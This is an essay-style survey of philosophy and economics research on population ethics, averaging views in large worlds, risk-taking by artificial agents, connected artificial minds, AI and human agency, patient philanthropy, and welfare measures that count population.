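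Pummer's main departure from Thomas is to look inside each life. Any suffering gives a requiring reason not to create that life, even if the life is good overall. Happiness gives only a permitting reason, and only so far as the alternative would contain less of it. In each of these cases, we can create Amy, Bobby or nobody:

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May we create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | No |
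| 40 happy years, no suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | Yes at first, no in the final theory |

In the top row, Amy's suffering counts against creating her. Her 60 happy years would justify creating her despite this if the alternative were to create nobody, but Bobby would have just as many happy years without the suffering. Real people who lived under worse climate change would probably suffer more, so the same reasoning favours cutting emissions.

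The middle row is harder to accept. Pummer says that most people who object to creating Amy there haven't really imagined a life without even mild boredom. He can't give that reply for the bottom row, which led him to change the theory. According to the lecture's abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's website, we are never required to improve future lives merely by increasing happiness. After a question from Tomi Francis at the lecture, Pummer added what he calls the Silencing Principle. Bobby's 20 extra happy years give a permitting reason to create him rather than Amy. Under this principle, that reason also cancels much of the reason against creating him. Amy's suffering still counts fully, so it is wrong to create her.

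The change matters for ordinary health policy. Pummer's handout has a case in which investing in vaccines means that future people die at 60 instead of 40, but they are different people from those who would otherwise have existed. The paper adds that the longer lives probably contain more suffering, say nine months instead of six. Without silencing, the requiring reasons would favour the shorter lives, and the extra happiness would only make the vaccines permissible. With silencing, we ought to invest in the vaccines, provided 20 happy years cancel more than three months of suffering.

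But the extra happiness works only by cancelling Bobby's suffering, so the case for creating him can never be stronger than the reason to avoid the suffering in Amy's life. Suppose each of them suffers only a pinprick. Creating Amy instead of Bobby is still wrong, but a trivial burden on somebody else could make it permissible. Without the pinpricks, it is permissible anyway. It is odd that a gap of 20 happy years should depend on a pinprick to matter. This limit also affects the case for cutting emissions, which burdens eight billion people. Pummer leaves open how to weigh their interests against those of future people.

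His view on extinction is closer to Thomas's. He holds that future happiness puts us under no moral pressure to survive or settle space, though it can help make doing so permissible. He doesn't decide whether we may let 100 people die for a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people.

### Thornley's dilemma

Two months before Pummer's lecture, Elliott Thornley argued at a joint workshop of GPI and St Andrews that all such views fail. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley 2024) argues against the claim that, other things equal, we may but needn't create people with good lives. Philosophers usually use Parfit's non-identity problem against a different claim, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A growing number of philosophers accept that we may create the worse-off person, so Thornley wanted an argument that also works against them.

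They hold what he calls narrow views. If we can create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100, these views permit either choice. Now add the option of creating both at level 10. Creating Amy alone at 1 seems wrong, because we could have given her a better life and Bobby a good one too. Creating both at 10 seems wrong, because we could have created Bobby alone at 100. But if only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible, adding an option that we mustn't choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

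If the lives contain no suffering, Pummer's rules lead to this last result. Amy at 1 has a complaint because she could have had 10, and Bobby at 10 has one because he could have had 100. Pummer could say that a complaint is legitimate even when meeting it would wrong somebody else. This is a real drawback, but it may be more tolerable than Thornley suggests. We already accept that new options can make old ones wrong. In one of Pummer's rescue cases, you may either save Albert at great sacrifice to yourself or save nobody, but once you can also save Betty with no further sacrifice, you mustn't save only Albert. That case differs from Amy and Bobby's because saving both people is permissible, while creating both at level 10 is not.

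On wide views, it is wrong to create Amy with wellbeing 1 instead of Bobby with wellbeing 100. These views face a problem when you make the choices one at a time. Suppose you have Amy now and decide decades later not to have Bobby. Each choice looks permissible alone, since Amy's life is good and nobody has to create Bobby. If a wide view allows this sequence, then it matters morally whether you act by pulling one lever or two. If it forbids the sequence, then whether you must have Bobby depends on whether you had Amy decades earlier.

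A reader of Thornley's EA Forum post accepted the second result for people who know in advance that they will face both choices, and attributed other cases to bad luck. Thornley replied that this view would seem to forbid having a child at level 100 if you had earlier turned down having a different child at 101, which is hard to defend.

Narrow views face other recent criticism. David Boonin accepts that we may create the worse-off of two possible people when both lives would be worth living. Risberg replied in 2023, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, that Boonin's argument would also permit creating a person whose life isn't worth living instead of one whose life is.

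Thornley concludes that we are required to create people with good lives when all else is equal, and that this plausibly gives governments more reason to reduce the risk of extinction. How much more reason they have depends on which views replace the ones he rejects.

### Average well-being in a crowded universe

One candidate is the average view. It seems to make a huge happy future much less important, because adding people can raise average wellbeing only so far. In *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney argued that this changes once the average includes everyone our choices don't affect, such as past people, animals and distant aliens.

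If *k* people at level *w* join *N* people whose average is *m*, the average changes by

(*Nm* + *kw*)/(*N* + *k*) − *m* = *k*(*w* − *m*)/(*N* + *k*)

When *N* is much larger than *k*, we can rank the options by *k*(*w* − *m*), the sum of how far each added person's welfare is above *m*. Philosophers call this a critical-level view, with *m* as the critical level. If *m* is zero, it matches the total view.

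In Tarsney's example, ten billion people live at level 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them alone and create 10³² people at 1.5. On the average view, the first option is better, by 2 to 1.5. If we also count 10¹³ unaffected individuals with an average level of zero, the first option brings the overall average to only 0.002, while the second still brings it to almost exactly 1.5. The second option is then better on the average view, as it is on the total view.

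The two views can still disagree about long shots. The newcomers in this example vastly outnumber the background population, so the average doesn't grow in proportion to their number. Suppose the attempt to create them might fail and leave everything as it is. The total view still favours trying if the chance of success is above about 7 × 10⁻²³, but maximising the expected average requires a chance above 1 in 1,500. Thomas's version, which divides the expected total by the expected number of people, has almost exactly the same threshold as the total view. The choice between these two ways of averaging therefore matters greatly for arguments that rely on tiny probabilities.

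The background is large. Tarsney counts about 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived and at least 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if all nonhuman mammals are treated as mice and given less weight for their shorter lives and fewer neurons, the total is 2.3 × 10¹³. Tarsney gives two answers to the objection that we should care only about the part of the world we can affect: this leads to inconsistent plans over time, and most people alive are background to most of our decisions anyway. The second answer is weaker for extinction, which would affect everyone alive and everyone to come.

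The average welfare of the background population, *m*, is much harder to estimate. If that population is mostly small animals, *m* may be near zero, and a happy human future is a huge improvement. If it is mostly advanced aliens, nobody knows what *m* is, and our descendants could lower the average. Tarsney's result therefore supports the claim that the far future matters enormously on the average view, but not the claim that a larger happy population is always better.

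It also removes one of the average view's main attractions. If the background population is large enough and its welfare is at level zero, the average view implies, as the total view does, that adding a vast number of lives barely worth living is better than adding a moderate number of excellent ones.

According to the seminar announcement on Oxford Talks, we are in fact in the limit where the results apply. In the talk, Tarsney said only that this was plausible, and asked the audience for help in making the point more general. Tarsney and Thomas published the work in *Ergo* as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). Their results cover theories that rank worlds by how many individuals live at each level of well-being. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry also cares which people would exist anyway, so they can accept all the mathematics without feeling obliged to create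 more happy people.

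## Artificial agents, economic growth and when to give

### Whose risk does a machine take?

A week before Tarsney's seminar on averages, the decision theorist Johanna Thoma asked whether machines that make choices for us should always maximise expected value. In one example from *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the software running a rescue centre has only one team to send to two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first accident, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many of us would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither obviously irrational nor obviously wrong. For anyone who disagrees, the example can be changed so that the chance of saving three is 34% and the gamble saves only 1.02 people on average.

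Taking the certain rescue is risk averse, which means accepting a lower expected amount of a good in return for less spread in the possible outcomes. Economists often explain risk aversion by diminishing returns. If the utility of money is its square root, a sure £100 has a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of only 8.66. That explanation fails here because the third life saved matters as much as the first. Thoma calls this caution about value itself pure risk aversion. Artificial agents built in the standard way can't show it, because engineers write an objective function, which scores how well each outcome meets the system's goals, and have the system maximise the expected score.

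Thoma then considers 100 independent rescues of the same kind, which weakens the apparent case for more cautious machines. Always taking the certain option saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04% (Thoma said under 0.5%). Turning down the gambles now seems unreasonable. A human coordinator might face such a choice once in a career, but whoever writes the software chooses for all 100 cases at once.

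The resulting question is whom the machine acts for, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. If it acts for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person it replaces, it may need to be cautious or have an adjustable setting for caution. If it acts for a "high-level" agent, such as its designer or a regulator representing society, it should simply maximise expected lives saved.

A common argument for deferring to the user is that a company would be paternalistic to impose its ethics on other people's cars. Thoma replies that this assumes the choice was the user's to begin with. She has more sympathy for the argument that Google should stay neutral because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take. Users also choose whether to switch the machine on and have to live with the memory if it kills someone. If we hold them responsible for the harm, it seems unfair to give them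 a machine whose choices make sense only from the designer's position.

On the other hand, designers do determine what happens in all these cases. To build cautious machines, they would have to ignore that more people will almost certainly die. They also have to think about how self-driving cars interact, since every owner might choose a setting that puts their own passengers first, which would leave everyone worse off. And it is partly luck whose car ends up having to harm someone, which is a reason not to put all the blame on that owner.

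The accident victims also have a stake in the choice. Suppose you will be one of the four victims but don't know which. The certain rescue gives you a 25% chance of survival and the gamble gives you 37.5%, so you should prefer the gamble even if the choice arises only once. Thoma sets aside how risks are distributed between people, but this comparison should count for more than the user's preference for caution.

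The argument from repetition also has limits. If each gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people, 100 gambles have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people. It takes more than 30,000 gambles to bring the chance of saving less than one person per gamble below 0.5%. Repetition helps only if errors cancel out, but machines running the same software share its mistakes. If the software puts the chance at 50% and it is really 30%, gambling saves fewer people on average than saving one for certain each time, and repetition makes that result more certain. The argument also doesn't help with the long shots used to support longtermism. There is only one humanity to save, and donors would have to make Tarsney's grant about 5 × 10¹⁷ times before we could expect it to lead to Dyson spheres once.

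Some writers say that designers, users and others share agency and responsibility. Thoma replies that this doesn't settle the matter, because the parties can't negotiate a decision until they know whether it concerns one rescue or a hundred. That argument is slightly incomplete, because they could negotiate the setting itself, for example by agreeing to gamble only when it saves at least a quarter more people on average. But neither perspective would justify that rule, so it would be even less clear who should be held responsible for the results.

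Thoma does not choose between designing artificial agents for society and designing them for the user. The first imposes choices where people normally have some leeway, and may leave users feeling that they are not responsible for the results. The second almost certainly leads to worse results overall.

In the 2022 chapter version, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma separates the question of whose perspective a machine should take from who is responsible for it. A company could build a car around its best estimate of drivers' values without giving drivers any control, and most of the responsibility might then stay with the company. Thoma also counts local authorities among the low-level agents. One that runs a rescue centre will handle many accidents, so it has reason to gamble even as a user. The conflict is strongest for private owners, who may face such a choice once or never.

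### Minds that overlap

Thoma's machines are tools that act for people, but Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, considered machines with welfare of their own in a June 2022 workshop talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*. Drawing on joint work with Luke Roelofs, he suggested that if minds can be connected, so can the subjects of morality.

Some minds might share experiences directly. The Hogan twins, whose brains are connected, report that they can see through each other's eyes. Two minds might also overlap, so that the same mental state belongs to both, or a large mind might consist of smaller ones. Conscious AI systems could be connected in all these ways on a much greater scale. Sebo assumes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what it does, and so needn't be biological.

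He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity. An arm, a person and a human pyramid all have centres of gravity at the same time, and which one we use depends on what we want to explain. If selves work like this, parts of a person, whole persons and groups could all have welfare, rights and duties at once. The comparison works well for character, since we might trust someone more when they are sober than when they are drunk, and still need a view of the whole person before marrying them. It works less well for welfare, because a centre of gravity is a useful fiction, while whether a group feels pain doesn't depend on whether it is useful to say so.

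The hardest case is a single pleasure that two minds share, which could count once or twice. Sebo would probably count it once and add any further pleasure that each mind takes in having it. But then a million minds sharing one agony would be no worse than one mind suffering it alone, unless the sharing caused further distress. If we instead count it once per mind, connecting a million minds to one pleasure makes it a million times as valuable. Both results are hard to accept, and on the total view the choice could change the value of a future full of digital minds by many orders of magnitude.

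### Acemoglu on human agency

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave his Atkinson lecture, *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI*, on 16 May 2024. According to the abstract, he considers people's ability to make the decisions that shape their lives a fundamental value, and sees two threats to it. Society increasingly prizes the analytical skill that goes with a college education above other talents, and digital technology pushes people aside. Together these have widened the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. He expects AI to make this worse if the industry keeps pursuing artificial general intelligence and excessive automation, but thinks developing the technology in a different direction could strengthen human agency.

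Acemoglu later put the warning more strongly in *Will we squander the AI opportunity?*, a column in The Edge Malaysia. He wrote that the main danger may be that AI will leave people less able to learn, experiment and find meaning in what they do, while a few companies gain power over everyone else. He contrasted this with the danger of superintelligent machines ruling over us, which is close to Greaves's worry about the values built into AI.

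In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu what external standard he uses to decide which ideas are right. Acemoglu said he didn't have one. He starts from individual freedom, because a meaningful life depends on it and because improving the human condition takes individual initiative. If machines can supply that initiative, the second reason gets weaker but the first doesn't. Still, someone who cares only about total well-being would want to know how much worse off people are when they have less to decide.

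Philip Trammell, the economist whose work on the timing of giving was recorded by GPI, has doubts about a method Acemoglu has used to estimate AI's economic effects. The method divides jobs into tasks and asks which of them AI can do. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gave an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to write him an email and then discuss it on a call. A language model could have written the email, but she would have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Counting tasks suggests that AI could do half of this job, but it saves no time until it can also handle the call. Trammell concludes that the effects on growth could come later and more suddenly than these models predict. There would then be less warning, which would make it harder to change course as Acemoglu hopes.

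Trammell's work on AI and growth is separate from his GPI talk. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) argues that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall. Trammell is now at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he studies how much the need to run experiments one after another would slow automated research.

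### Trammell on giving later

In March 2019, Trammell presented a paper called "Timing for Patient Altruists" at the GPI workshop, in a talk that was not recorded. According to its abstract in GPI's programme, donors with little or no pure time preference should probably be investing most of their money in most circumstances. Trammell gave the recorded talk, *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, to a general audience at EA Global in San Francisco that June. He gave more attention there to whether donors' values will change and whether we live at an unusually important time. He explained the argument at length in a podcast interview on "patient philanthropy" with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020).

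If $1,000 earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $131,500 in a century. (The figure in the podcast's introduction is $125,000.) But helping people gets more expensive as they get richer. If the cost of a given benefit rises by 3% a year, the money still does 6.8 times as much good after 100 years as it would today. Trammell's explanation is that interest rates are high partly because most people care less about their own future, and less still about their descendants, so a donor who doesn't share this impatience can gain by investing.

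Land prices offer some evidence. According to Trammell, a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so the years after the first 100 account for about 10% of the land's price. That implies that the annual interest rate exceeds the annual growth rate of rents by about 2.3 percentage points, close to the gap in the example.

Someone could seize the money, or later trustees could spend it on something else. After a quick look at institutions meant to last, Trammell very tentatively put the combined risk at 0.5% a year. In the example, that cuts the gain from waiting a century from 6.8 to 4.1. At 2% a year it falls to 0.9, and giving now is better. Trammell left out family trusts, which have done badly, because he didn't think a charitable fund would resemble them. His other examples are mixed. Medieval religious orders took vows of poverty and often had palaces 200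 years later. Islamic charitable endowments came to own more than a tenth of some economies and did much of what their founders wanted, but eventually declined because of expropriation and war.

Trammell thinks uncertainty about the risk favours waiting. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4% a year, waiting a century would do 2.1 times as much good as giving now, averaged across the two cases, with almost all of that coming from the 0.5% case. Calculating with the average rate of 2.25% instead would give only 0.7 times as much. Much of the value in Tarsney's model comes from stable futures in the same way. A fund that succeeds may also become less safe, because a huge amount of unspent money attracts governments. Trammell suggests spreading the money across many donors' funds, which might help against a lawsuit or a corrupt trustee but less against a tax on all of them.

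*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* makes a different objection. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now, the recipients can invest it themselves, and at 7% a year they would have $8.68 trillion in a century. If they would rather spend it, the donor needs a reason to overrule them. Trammell's premise suggests that they may give too little weight to their descendants. That is a consistent answer, but it means leaving someone in poverty today for the sake of people who will probably be richer.

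The last objection is that the present may be unusually important. Trammell finds it suspicious that people working on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk have all concluded that their own cause is especially urgent now. But he grants that anyone who expects AI to transform society within about a decade has a strong reason to spend soon, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make everyone so rich that there is little left for donors to do.

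Many donors now face the question of when to give on a timescale of years. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill discusses saving money for a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development and donors could pay for huge amounts of AI research on problems such as biodefence. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies that donors should spend while humans still have some power. This is a serious problem for patient donors, because the intelligence explosion that makes their money most useful could also take away their control of it.

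Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who differ in patience but pay for the same public good. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders pay for all of it at first and the patient ones take over later. So the advice to wait is strongest for causes that impatient donors already fund, and weaker for neglected ones such as reducing existential risk.

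### Counting people as growth

At Stanford, Trammell works with Charles Jones, whose June 2024 workshop talk applied the total view to economic history. Economists usually measure growth by consumption per person, which ignores how many people there are to enjoy it. In the paper behind the talk, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024), in *Population and Welfare*, take a country's welfare in a given year to be the number of people, *N*, multiplied by the utility each gets from consumption, *u*(*c*). They then express its growth in terms of consumption:

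welfare growth = *v* × population growth + growth in consumption per person

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The estimate for the United States in 2006 starts from the $7.4 million that the government uses as the value of preventing one death. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times the average consumption of $38,000. Poorer countries have a lower *v* because an extra dollar is worth more there relative to an extra year of life. The average across countries is 2.7, so one percentage point of population growth counts as much as 2.7 points of consumption growth.

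Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, welfare measured this way grew by an average of 6.2% a year, compared with 2.1% for consumption per person. Population growth accounts for about two thirds of the growth in welfare.

The paper infers the value of life from what people will pay to avoid dying. Its result depends on the assumption that a year lived by someone new is worth as much as an extra year for someone who already exists. Anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry will reject this assumption. They could still count the part of population growth that comes from people living longer, but not the part that comes from extra births.

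The method also requires a level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. With the paper's main utility function, that level is about $290 a year in 2006 prices. An additional person living below it would reduce welfare, and one living just above it would add almost nothing. A higher level would shrink the contribution of population growth, especially in poor countries.

Jones and his co-authors don't conclude that governments should encourage larger families. Their calculation leaves out the pollution that extra people cause and the ideas they contribute, and it measures welfare year by year without adding the effects on later generations.
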